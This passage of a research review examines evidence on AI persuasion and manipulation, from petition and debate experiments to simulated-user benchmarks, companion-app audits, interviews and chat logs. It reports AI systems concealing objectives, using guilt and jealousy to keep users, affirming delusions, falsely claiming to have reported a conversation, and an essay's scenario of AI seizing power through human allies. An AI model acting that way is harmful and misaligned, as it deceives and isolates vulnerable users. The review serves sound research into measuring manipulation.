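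The policy participants couldn't seek advice during the study either, because Akbulut and colleagues barred them from leaving the browser window to stop them discovering that the campaign groups were invented. The rule applied to everyone, so the study can't show whether a second opinion would have protected people. Researchers have reason to look for the same tactic in settings where users do have people to consult, because induced doubt was linked to belief change.

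One of the hidden incentives in *The Hidden Puppet Master* comes closer to isolation, because the model tries to make the user more dependent on it. A participant might ask for help with loneliness and afterwards rate the statement that AI can provide emotional support. But a person can believe that and still talk to friends and family as often as before. Shen and colleagues measured beliefs immediately after the chat and did not follow participants up, so they couldn't tell whether anyone relied less on other people.

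Akbulut and colleagues say that companionship, romance and mental health settings may also need testing. Google published earlier results from this method in its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, so these gaps in testing affect what the company can claim about a released product.

### Commitments on the way to a petition

A later pair of experiments had models use a form of escalation. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recruited 14,779 British adults and had models try to persuade them to sign real petitions on subjects such as child poverty and the protection of trees, in conversations that averaged seven minutes. The models were told to hide their aim, so every version of the conversation would count as manipulation under a definition based on hidden objectives.

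Only people who entered their name and email address and submitted the form counted as having signed. In the first experiment, talking to a persuasive model raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points compared with a chat about a neutral subject. In the second, the average rise was 19.7 points.

The second experiment compared eight strategies, with about 1,000 people assigned to each. In commitment escalation, the model led the participant from shared values to a stated intention and then to an explicit pledge. This strategy raised signing by 20.6 points. Giving facts about the issue raised it by 16.2 points, and letting the model combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points.

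The 4.4-point gap between commitment escalation and facts is roughly the margin of error for two groups of this size. A strategy that helped people plan when and how they would act did about as well as commitment escalation, at 21.2 points. The experiment is strong evidence that a short conversation can get people to sign, but only weak evidence that a series of growing commitments works especially well.

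Chartrand and colleagues found that the foot-in-the-door technique backfired when the same person made a second request immediately. In this experiment, a model got people to make several commitments within minutes, and signing still rose. However, the final request came from a form on the screen, and the earlier steps were statements rather than favours. The control group had heard nothing about the cause, so the total effect includes the influence of everything else the model said. To isolate the effect of the commitments, the researchers would have needed a group in which the model discussed the same cause for just as long without seeking commitments, then asked for a signature.

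These experiments do better than most on the coverage test. The model used the tactic because the researchers told it to, participants reported afterwards how strongly they had felt it, and the outcome was a real action. The tactic's own effect is uncertain because the comparison is missing. The experiments also did not measure propensity, since nobody recorded whether a model would seek commitments without instructions.

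The strategies that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the least effective way to get them to sign. Across versions of the conversation, Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing. They had only 15 versions in the first experiment and eight in the second, so they could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

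A further analysis suggests why the effects may differ. Opinions shifted mainly among people who did not already support the petition, whereas signing rose mainly among people who did. Organised persuaders also depend on people who are already sympathetic, such as strangers who accept a recruiter's dinner invitation. Measuring only their opinions would show little change, even as they agreed to more and more requests.

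### AI against debaters and canvassers

Unlike the experiments above, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with skilled humans. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Participants chatted by text with a person or an AI, and the researchers didn't tell them which. In three of the experiments, the persuader tried to change the participant's opinion of a British policy. The table shows the average change on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral chat.

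| Persuaders | Number | Change in opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen crowd workers | 132 | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points |
| AI models | six models | about 13 points |

The human experts had good reason to try hard, since the best persuaders in each group won up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policies themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing. For the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they put more facts in their messages, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

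The AI's advantage came largely from how much it could write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' speed and message length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The researchers restricted both at once, so it is unclear whether length or speed mattered more.

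The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when unrestricted and 12 when restricted. Across the human and AI groups, those that made more claims changed opinions more. The AI had instructions to persuade with information, so it isn't surprising that information accounts for its success. But facts about the issue were the weakest strategy on petitions.

Whether this counts as manipulation depends on how the claims persuade the listener. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim may add a little support, or that a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. Both would be compatible with rational persuasion. But people may also take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The total number of claims predicted success better than the number of accurate claims, and participants were bad at noticing when their partner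 had made things up. A listener who can't check the claims and is persuaded by their number hasn't had much chance to reason about them.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with people who had a neutral chat, those who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more on average, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more, a difference of 14.7 pence. Clark reports a difference of 10.8 pence in *Import AI 462*, a newsletter on AI research, but the researchers have since revised that figure.

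Participants also rated Claude higher than the canvassers for drawing them into a series of commitments, although its instructions were to explain what donations achieve. But they rated it higher on all 14 questions about how their partner had influenced them. They may have credited a persuasive partner with every technique in the questions, so their ratings can't replace labels on the transcripts.

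### What the contest left out

The contest's rules excluded several advantages that organised persuaders usually have. Human persuaders couldn't copy and paste, or type while waiting for a reply, so they composed every message on the spot. A scam worker can paste in a prepared message and translate it with ChatGPT. Persuaders also had to talk to whoever the software assigned them, whereas a scam syndicate drops people who seem doubtful or poor.

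They were also talking to strangers, and the conversations about policy typically lasted 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced salespeople or negotiators might do better than the people they tested, and that an AI that outperforms strangers may not outperform people the listener already trusts. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each. Getting someone to give that much of their own money is a different task from getting them to share a £1 bonus.

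The effects also faded. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the policy experiments gave their opinions again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. When people from the fourth experiment received another £1, those who had talked to Claude or a canvasser did not give detectably more than the control group.

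An organised persuader follows up within hours or days, and may get a deposit or a signed form before the person's enthusiasm fades. An experiment in which people talk to an AI once and then hear nothing for a long time leaves out these steps, so it may underestimate what the same AI could do with daily contact. But the effects of repeated conversations might also level off as people grew bored or suspicious.

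### Do the best human persuaders mark a ceiling?

Leading a mass movement takes much more than beating debaters in a text chat, and people disagree about how much more persuasive AI could become. The online essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that it wouldn't have to become much more persuasive to be dangerous. Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon gained control of countries with human abilities, so an AI seeking power could find ambitious people and help them do the same. It could back many candidates at once, drop those who failed and wait years for a crisis.

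One objection the essay considers is that power resembles an efficient market, in which people notice new methods of influence and resist them, so nobody keeps an advantage for long. The essay responds that revolutions happen anyway and that some dictators held power for life. Another objection is that these dictators were lucky. The essay responds that they wanted power unusually strongly, and that Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans years in advance, which would be a strange coincidence if ambition and planning had made no difference.

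That answer has the same weakness as a seduction coach's success stories, because it starts with people who succeeded. The essay acknowledges that most people with such ambitions fail. To estimate how much skill contributed, a historian would also need to study would-be dictators who planned just as carefully and failed.

Some commenters on the essay doubt that AI will soon surpass people at persuasion. One argues that human survival and reproduction have long depended on persuading others, so evolution has probably already made people good at it. Mathematical ability faced no such pressure, so AI may have more room to overtake people there. The same commenter admits that language models already write persuasive legal arguments and posts on a debating forum. Another replies that those settings reward research and careful reasoning, which differ from whatever skills Charles Manson used to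 build a cult.

The contest with debaters partly supports both camps. Among 275 debaters and crowd workers, the best individual had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, four points below the AI's average in the same experiments, so it is clearly possible to be more persuasive than these people were. But when the AI had to write at human speed, it was no more persuasive than a coached debater with the same number of words. Evolution may well have made people good at choosing what to say without making them fast at saying it.

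The contest can't show whether AI could match history's most exceptional persuaders. A leader with Lenin's gifts might be one person in many millions, but the tournament that supplied the best crowd workers had only 1,154 entrants. Most persuaders also held fewer than 30 conversations, too few to measure an individual's talent precisely.

It's also unclear how much of those leaders' power came from persuasion. A commenter on the essay says that Manson controlled his followers with drugs and power games as well as words. Dictators could imprison people who disagreed with them. If these leaders succeeded through force and organisation, we can't learn much from them about what a human or an AI could achieve by talking. The essay's proposal partly avoids this problem, since an AI working through human allies could use their organisations too. But another commenter asks what such an AI would do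 with power while it still needed people to keep society running.

The number of people a chatbot can reach may matter more than how persuasive it is. The Unification Church had to house and feed its workshop guests, most of whom never joined. A chatbot that won over one user in 10,000 would gain 1,000 followers from ten million users, at very little cost per conversation. However, companies can restrict what their chatbots do, and people can stop replying. The participants in these experiments were paid to keep talking, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that such attention would be hard to get elsewhere.

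## Benchmarks that replace the person with a simulated user

Experiments with thousands of paid participants are slow and expensive, and some tactics would be unethical to try on anyone. Many benchmarks (standard tests that researchers can run on many models) avoid both problems by having a second language model play the human. Researchers can make this simulated user lonely, gullible or close to bankruptcy without hurting anyone, but it may not react as a person would.

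### From scenario to score

Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CogManip*, used this method to test 13 models for 15 manipulation strategies. Their procedure had five steps:

1. The researchers prepared 1,000 scenarios. In one example, someone close to retirement has to choose between safe bank deposits and investments with higher but uncertain returns. This person understands little about finance and can't accept any loss.
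2. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the person. It received a profile that included the person's psychological weaknesses, and it opened the conversation by asking for advice.
3. The model under test played the AI assistant. It received the same profile, along with a hidden objective.
4. The two models talked for four turns. Before each reply, the tested model wrote down its strategy, which the simulated user couldn't see.
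5. A model judge read the replies and the strategy notes, then scored the dialogue.

The scenarios covered five areas, with 200 in each: emotional support, unclear rules, civic issues, consumer choices and life planning. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote most of them, and the researchers removed duplicates and illogical ones.

The judge, another version of GPT-4o, gave each strategy a score from 0 to 10, so the total could reach 150. It also rated the simulated user's resistance from 0 to 1, where 1 meant the user kept its independent judgement throughout.

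### Models and strategies with high scores

Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 each averaged more than 30 points and scored significantly higher than each of the other nine models. These four were among the five most capable models in the test, according to a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. The fifth, GPT-5.4, scored significantly lower for manipulation, so a more capable model isn't necessarily more manipulative.

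However, an OpenAI model was judging GPT-5.4. *CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI companions, found that model judges favoured models from their own company by roughly 0.2 to 0.3 points on a ten-point scale. A bias that small probably wouldn't account for the whole gap.

Three of the assistant's strategies averaged more than 3 points each: flattering or over-sympathising with the user to win trust, claiming to share the user's goals while pursuing its own, and pretending to be neutral. Encouraging dependence and playing down risks by redefining terms each averaged between 2 and 3. Invented facts and false claims of authority were rarer. The judge never found an assistant flatly denying something the user had said about their own experience.

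The instructions explain part of this pattern, because they told the assistant to plan how it would reach its hidden objective and never to mention that objective. A model that obeyed was already concealing a goal, which is most of what two of the three most common strategies involve. The threshold for scoring was also low, since the judge was told to count even one extra sympathetic sentence if the assistant had planned it, and not to give zeros lightly. The scores therefore show how models behave when given a motive and a list of the user's weaknesses, and they probably overstate how much manipulation an ordinary user would encounter.

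Yue and colleagues then gave two of the models different instructions. When they told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, its score for encouraging dependence fell by 1.41 points and its score for emotional blackmail by 1.03, but its scores for pretended neutrality and hidden goals rose. The researchers suggest that the model had simply become more cautious. If so, the judge may sometimes have scored real neutrality as pretended.

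Attempts to redefine the problem were most common in the early turns, while emotional blackmail and encouraging dependence appeared mainly in the later ones. A test that stopped after one reply would have missed much of the emotional pressure.

### Manipulation scores and the simulated user's resistance

Higher manipulation scores went with lower resistance, with a correlation of about −0.89, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Emotional blackmail and encouraging dependence were most strongly linked to low resistance. Yue and colleagues conclude that stronger manipulation affects the user more, but this correlation is weak evidence about real people.

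The simulated user and the judge were both versions of GPT-4o. They may have learned the same patterns of how a manipulated person talks from the same training text. If those patterns are wrong, the test would not reveal it, because it included no human decisions that could contradict them. The judge also produced both numbers in a single reading, after seeing the assistant's strategy notes. After listing several manipulative strategies, it might rate the user as less independent regardless of what the user had written.

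The researchers also wrote some of the effect into the simulated user's instructions, which gave it a 30 to 60 per cent chance of wavering whenever the assistant targeted one of its weaknesses. An assistant that targeted more weaknesses should therefore have met less resistance, even if GPT-4o had no insight into human psychology.

Averaging also makes the relationship look tighter. The correlation is calculated from 65 points, one for each model in each of the five areas, and each point averages 200 dialogues. Differences between conversations largely cancel out, so the correlation across individual dialogues could be much weaker.

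The judge's manipulation scores agreed only moderately with those of human annotators. Fourteen people scored 1,680 of the dialogues, and the correlation with the judge's scores was 0.459 after the researchers adjusted for each person's scoring habits. The judge's scores therefore account for about a fifth of the variation in the human ones. Some of the mismatch may come from the annotators, whose scoring habits differed widely.

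Fine-grained scores from a model judge are especially doubtful. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) asked a model judge to rate how hard another model was trying to persuade. The judge could tell fairly well whether the model was trying at all, but on a 100-step scale it did hardly better than chance and chose certain numbers, such as 85, far too often.

Results from real people also call for caution. Shen and colleagues' scores for manipulative tactics, for example, had almost no relation to how far people's beliefs moved. Belief change isn't the same as resistance, but some relationship should have appeared if manipulation scores predicted human reactions as well as they predicted GPT-4o's.

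### Helping a user to manipulate someone else

A chatbot can also help manipulate someone without talking to them, as ChatGPT did when scam workers used it to draft their replies. *Agentic Relationship Harm* tests for this with 110 prompts. Half come from an attacker, who might want to make someone emotionally dependent, and half from a possible victim, who might suspect that a new partner is trying to isolate them. A good model should refuse the attacker and help the victim, so a model that refuses every question about relationships would do badly.

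The scoring categories draw partly on research into coercive control. They include isolation, pressure to be exclusive, and moving the target to another platform, an early step in romance scams. Gradual escalation is mentioned in the explanation of the categories but is not in the final list of labels.

Llama 3.2, a small model run on a local computer without internet access, gave harmful help on 38 of the 55 attacker prompts (69 per cent) and on one of the 55 victim prompts. Adding a general safety instruction reduced the attacker figure only to 60 per cent.

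The researchers then added a filter that replaced risky answers to attackers with a refusal, and the judge found no harmful help. This was almost guaranteed, because the filter used the same judge's scores to decide what to block. A second judge, GPT-5.4, also found none, which is better evidence. The main test gave the filter an advantage by identifying which prompts came from attackers. Without this information, the filter blocked a useful answer to someone who had asked whether a chat partner was being manipulative.

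Three people labelled 60 of the model's answers. After correction for chance, their agreement was 0.90 out of 1 on which answers were refusals, but only 0.49 on which gave harmful help. Some disagreement is understandable, because advice on winning back someone who has pulled away can be kind or controlling depending on who wants it and why.

The main results combine all forms of harmful help, so they don't show how often the model helped with isolation. A small local model is also a poor guide to commercial chatbots, which usually have more safety training.

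But larger models have shown a related weakness. The Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE), by Kowal and colleagues, measures whether a model will try to talk a simulated user into a belief or action. GPT-4o tried on 59 of 100 clearly harmful topics, including violence and human trafficking. It refused every time the researchers asked for direct help with the same acts, so a test of direct help alone would have missed these attempts.

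### Labels for escalation, isolation and commitment

Some benchmarks replace the person with a single written prompt, which costs even less than simulating a user. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used 660 prompts to test 14 models for six "dark patterns", a term from web design for features that steer users against their intentions. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) contains 368 prompts based on Reddit posts about AI companions, such as one in which a user says that only the AI understands them.

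The table shows which benchmarks have a label for each tactic. No human talked to a tested model in any of them, and every conversation took place in one session.

| Benchmark | Length | Escalation | Isolation | Commitment | Part played by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogManip | 4 turns | No | Partly | No | Scored transcripts |
| Agentic Relationship Harm | 1 prompt, some with a written history | No | Yes | No | Labelled answers |
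| INTIMA | 1 prompt | No | Yes | No | Wrote the Reddit posts |
| CompanionBench | 20 turns | Partly | Partly | No | Past chats trained the simulated user |
| DarkBench | 1 prompt | No | No | No | Reviewed the judges' labels |
| APE | 3 turns | No | No | No | Labelled messages |

None of the six has a label for commitment. If an assistant persuaded the pensioner to open a small trial account and later cited that account as a reason to invest more, a judge might notice flattery or false urgency but would have no category for the early agreement.

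Benchmarks cover isolation better. INTIMA labels a reply as isolation when it presents the AI as better than human company. This was the rarest companionship-building behaviour in the four models that Kaffee and colleagues tested. That is only mildly reassuring, because a single reply gives a model little opportunity to undermine a user's friendships. INTIMA also labels replies that encourage the user to turn to other people, so it can distinguish a model that protects the user's relationships from one that merely ignores them. Kaffee and colleagues were most concerned that models set fewer boundaries when users seemed most vulnerable.

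CogManip and CompanionBench cover isolation only in part. CogManip's dependence category includes disparaging outside sources of help. CompanionBench penalises an assistant for fostering dependence, and for judging a third party when the user describes a conflict. But neither checks whether the user still has anyone else to consult. DarkBench comes closest with its "user retention" category, which covers building a false sense of friendship, though friendship with a chatbot can leave the user's other friendships intact. The behaviour appeared in 77 per cent of the conversations designed to provoke it, but the models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

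CompanionBench is the only one of these benchmarks that tracks growing intimacy. Its simulated user has secrets at three depths, reveals more when the assistant shows real understanding, and withdraws when the assistant judges, lectures or rushes. Liu and colleagues treat deeper disclosure as a sign of earned trust. A patient romance scammer would also try to earn that trust, so this measure alone can't distinguish a good companion from a scammer. None of the 28 models typically got past the middle depth in 20 turns, which the researchers attribute partly to the single-session limit.

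Two other benchmarks use several turns or several tactics but have a different focus. *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (2025) introduces PersuSafety, which has one model try to persuade another and records refusals and the use of unethical strategies. Models used more unethical strategies when they stood to benefit or were under pressure to succeed. According to Yue and colleagues, ChatbotManip covers eight strategies in four everyday settings.

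### How well a simulated user stands in for a person

Kowal and colleagues point out that researchers widely dispute whether language models can imitate human thinking well enough to stand in for people. The answer depends on what the simulated user is for. It only needs to be plausible if its job is to give the tested model someone to talk to, but if researchers also treat its reactions as a measure of harm, it has to give in when a person would, and for similar reasons.

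That requirement is hard to meet for these three tactics. A real customer who has told the neighbours about a new car would be embarrassed to back out. A simulated customer can say it told the neighbours, but it has no neighbours to face. It also has no savings to lose, and it spends only seconds on four turns of conversation. If it agrees to a larger request after a small one, it may be doing so only because people in similar stories do.

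Liu and colleagues made the most serious attempt at realism. They trained their simulated user on hundreds of thousands of messages that real people had sent to chatbots. This made it much better at sounding like a person writing to a chatbot. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell from 40.6 to 17.4 on messages from people whose messages weren't in the training data.

However, a simulated user can sound human without being influenced as a person would be. Only 2.28 per cent of the real material showed the kind of good AI response that might lead someone to confide deeply, so the researchers created artificial examples of deep disclosure. This is the behaviour that matters most for studying intimacy, and they had the least real data on it. The benchmark also has no human comparison group.

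Even measurements of the tested model's behaviour depend on which model plays the user. When Kowal and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the simulated user, the tested model, also GPT-4o, refused on 19 per cent of harmful topics instead of 28 and attempted persuasion on 71 per cent instead of 64. It tried to persuade on most topics with either simulated user, but a company comparing two models could easily mistake a difference of that size for an improvement.

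Google DeepMind's figures show a larger gap. When given only a goal, its model used manipulative cues about two and a half times as often with simulated users as with real people. The two rates come from separate sets of conversations, so the simulated users may not account for the whole difference. Still, it would be risky to assume that a rate measured with one kind of user would hold for the other.

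Making the conversations longer doesn't necessarily help. Kowal and colleagues found that attempts at persuasion became less common over ten turns, as the two models wandered off the subject or began flattering each other, so they settled on three turns. Slow escalation takes longer than that, and testing for it requires keeping a conversation between two language models realistic for many more turns.

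Researchers could check a simulated user by running a harmless scenario with both people and models, such as a request to sign a charity petition followed by a larger request. If the people and models gave in at similar rates and at similar points, researchers would have some reason to trust the simulation in similar scenarios that are too harmful to try on people. The same result would be much weaker support for a simulation of someone losing touch with their family.

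### The case for simulated conversations

Some behavior is too dangerous to test on people, but a simulated user lets researchers find out whether a model will do it before a person is exposed to it. Kowal and colleagues tested whether models would encourage someone to join a terrorist group, and no ethics board would let them try that on a volunteer. They note that even a persuasion experiment on a Reddit debating forum, which avoided the most dangerous topics, caused serious ethical concern because the forum's users didn't know about it.

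These tests are cheap enough to repeat whenever a company changes a model. APE takes about ten minutes to run on a commercial system. CompanionBench produced 14,000 conversations of 20 turns each in each of two languages, far more than most experiments with people could afford. When Liu and colleagues had the same judge score the English and Chinese conversations again, the model rankings were almost identical to the first ones, with correlations of 0.953 and 0.996. Tracking changes requires this kind of consistency, though it doesn't show that the judge's scores are correct.

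Researchers can also change one detail of a scenario and hold the rest constant, which is difficult with people. For example, they could run a sales scenario a thousand times with a sister who advises the simulated user against the purchase, and a thousand times without her. If the model began to question the sister's motives, the transcripts would show it trying to isolate the user, and no real relationship would be harmed.

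*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) already applies this kind of pressure in the opposite direction. Its simulated users press AI agents harder after each refusal, and sometimes start with an unrelated harmless task meant to build trust. To test a model as the persuader, researchers would have to let it choose its own requests, and the judge would need labels for escalating requests and for early agreements that the model later exploits.

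## AI companions and long chatbot conversations in real use

Simulated users can't lose friends or feel awkward about saying goodbye, so researchers have also studied real use by auditing companion apps, interviewing people who date chatbots and reading the logs of conversations that went badly. These records can show whether escalation, isolation and commitment occur outside experiments. They are much weaker evidence about causes, because users choose which chatbot to talk to, what to tell it and how long to stay.

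### What companion apps do when a user says goodbye

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot instead of just closing the app. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in 12 to 23 per cent of conversations in three collections of chats with real people. Longer conversations were more likely to include one. A user who says goodbye is declining to continue, so the next reply shows how the system handles a refusal.

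The researchers ran 200 conversations on each of six companion apps. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, and the researchers then sent a farewell from a prepared list. The users in this part of the study were therefore simulated, although the paper's abstract calls the messages "real farewells". Flourish, a wellness app, never replied manipulatively. The other five apps did so in 37.4 per cent of cases, from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz.

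To test whether such replies keep people talking, the team had 1,161 adults chat with a purpose-built companion for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. Each participant received either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies from the audit, chosen at random. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time people stayed afterwards |
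|---|---|---|
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds |
| Implies that leaving will hurt the chatbot | 21% | 42 seconds |
| Presses the user for an answer | 20% | 55 seconds |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 seconds |
| Describes holding the user back | 13% | 63 seconds |
| Carries on as if there had been no goodbye | 3% | Not tested |
| Neutral goodbye | – | 16 seconds |

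The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because some replies used more than one tactic.

De Freitas and colleagues report that the manipulative replies increased engagement by up to 14 times. The ratio is large because people who received the neutral goodbye did almost nothing afterwards. Even the most effective reply kept people less than 90 seconds longer.

Ordinary conversational habits may explain some of that time. The neutral reply wished the participant a peaceful day and needed no answer, whereas a hint that there is more to say invites one. A comparison group that received a friendly question would have shown how much the emotional pressure added.

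Two of the researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in about three-quarters of them the participant repeated that they wanted to leave, so the extra messages weren't all signs of interest. Curiosity and anger helped explain why people kept writing, but enjoyment and guilt did not.

Guilt might matter more after several months of daily conversation. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15. But ten minutes is a small difference compared with months, and the researchers did not repeat the comparison with the replies meant to cause guilt.

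In the last experiment, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and rated it. Replies that described restraint or implied emotional harm made people more inclined to quit the app. The hint did not, although people rated it as more manipulative than the neutral goodbye. A company that looked for manipulative replies by counting complaints and cancellations could therefore miss the reply that kept people in the conversation longest.

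### Sixteen people who dated a chatbot

The audit started each conversation from scratch, so it couldn't show how a relationship develops. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had dated an AI companion as young adults, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chat histories. Some had used companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, while others had relationships with general assistants, including ChatGPT and Claude.

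Several participants said the AI had made the first romantic move. One woman's companion ended an essay with thanks to its "human partner". When she asked what that meant, it asked whether she would be willing, and she said yes. Another participant's companion took her to an imaginary playground and more or less proposed. A third said he had set up a scene with separate rooms, but his companion climbed into his bed. When two participants objected to sexual advances, their companions argued or apologised and then carried on.

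This is good evidence that a companion can escalate a relationship, but it doesn't show how often that happens, because Chen and Hiniker recruited only people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI. The participants were also describing the start of the romance from memory, and even in human relationships, people often disagree about who made the first move.

The evidence on isolation is mixed. One companion acted jealous when a woman mentioned her boyfriend. When she visited him anyway, it sent notifications to her phone asking why she was with someone else, and she placated it by calling him her "boy best friend". When another participant's parents opposed her going to a concert, her companion said they might not understand how much it meant to her and promised always to support her. A third companion agreed that its user should go out and talk to people, but added that until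 then she always had the chatbot. A judge looking for hostile remarks about other people would probably pass this last reply because it encourages human company, even though it also presents the chatbot as a substitute.

Companions also asked for reassurance, which can work as a commitment tactic. One woman said that hers repeatedly asked whether she really loved it, and she kept swearing that she did. Each declaration may make it harder to leave without seeming to have lied. Another participant's companion would block her when they quarrelled. She would use up her free messages trying to win it back, and then had to pay for more.

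One companion threatened suicide when its user wanted to break up. Another user had based the character on someone from a novel who had a mental illness, so the threat may have come from the role rather than the company's intentions. The woman who received the threat told the researchers she was scared to try another AI relationship. Six of the 16 relationships had ended by the time of the study, so resistance to a break-up did not always succeed. Some participants also valued their relationships. One man said that talking to a companion that seemed to share his experience of autism helped his mental health and was worth $40.

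### Logs of conversations that ended in delusion

Chat logs preserve what both sides wrote, so they don't depend on memory as interviews do. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that using a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The researchers drew up 28 labels, had a version of Gemini apply them to every message, and checked a sample by hand.

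According to Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, a user in these conversations typically raises a grandiose or paranoid idea, and the chatbot affirms it and helps to build on it, without the objections a friend might make. In the logs, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5 per cent of its messages, and presented itself as sentient in 21.2 per cent.

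When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became 7.4 times more likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to suggest that it was sentient. After either side expressed romantic interest, the conversation lasted on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Moore and colleagues point out that these are correlations. Romantic messages may keep people talking, or people who already plan to talk for a long time may be more likely to send them.

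In a romance scam, the scammer leads the escalation. A chatbot that only returns affection is following the user, but it could still contribute to escalation because the user may treat each reply as encouragement to go further. To separate leading from following, researchers would need to record whether the user or the chatbot first introduced each new level of intimacy.

None of the 28 labels covers a chatbot that urges someone to avoid friends or relatives. The closest covers a chatbot's claim to understand the user as nobody else does. Another label applies when users say they feel alone, but they may have turned to the chatbot because of isolation that began years earlier. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside support in 56.4 per cent of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 per cent.

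After correction for chance, Gemini's labels agreed moderately well with the researchers' majority view overall (0.57 out of 1), but agreement on whether a chatbot had misrepresented its own abilities was only 0.08. That weakness matters because such false claims were important in the best-documented case.

Allan Brooks, a father of three in Cobourg, Ontario, spent much of May 2025 talking to ChatGPT. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) recounts that ChatGPT convinced him over three weeks that he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical theory. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later read more than a million words of the transcripts with Brooks's permission. According to *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025), ChatGPT told Brooks that the world's fate was in his hands and that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet.

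ChatGPT urged Brooks to contact other people, including the US National Security Agency, so the case doesn't fit a simple account of isolation. Contact with outsiders can correct a false belief if they hear the evidence and give an honest opinion. Writing to an agency to report the discovery of a global emergency is less likely to help, especially if no one replies.

When Brooks realised that he had been deluded, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. It said it had done so and that staff would review the case as a serious incident. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not report conversations. Someone less sceptical might have waited for a reply, but Brooks contacted the company's support team himself. The team first sent him instructions for changing what ChatGPT called him and remembered about him.

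Adler also reports that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. Existing software could therefore detect some of the problem, which it could not do in the friendly opening weeks of a romance scam.

These logs can't show how common such episodes are. Fortune (2025) reported in October that researchers knew of at least 17 people who had fallen into delusional spirals after long conversations with chatbots. OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of mania or psychosis (NPR, 2026), which would be 560,000 of 800 million users. Neither number measures how many people a chatbot made ill, because the first includes only reported cases and the second includes people who would have had symptoms anyway.

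Moore and colleagues excluded chat logs without signs of delusion, so all 19 users in the study necessarily showed such signs. The study also had no comparison group of people who talked to chatbots for just as long and came to no harm. If flattery is equally common in those people's conversations, it can't by itself explain why some users became deluded.

### A week of ordinary conversations with Claude

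In *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026), researchers at Anthropic and their colleagues used Claude models to classify a random sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, rather than starting from reported harm. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a user would come away with false beliefs, adopt value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their own values.

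Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million. But about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind.

Most conversations that risked distorting beliefs became worse as they went on. Typically, a user offered a suspicion, Claude confirmed it emphatically, and the user returned with a bigger one. Users did much of the escalating. Conversations in which people asked for moral verdicts or scripts to follow were more often stable.

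Some of the moral verdicts could have isolated people. In one group of conversations, users described their romantic partners and asked who was right. Claude called the partners manipulative or abusive and told users to leave or block them. Such advice may protect someone whose partner is violent. But Claude had only the user's account, and Sharma and colleagues found that it did little to help users work out what they wanted from the relationship. A label for isolation would need to account for how much information the system had when it advised a user to break off contact.

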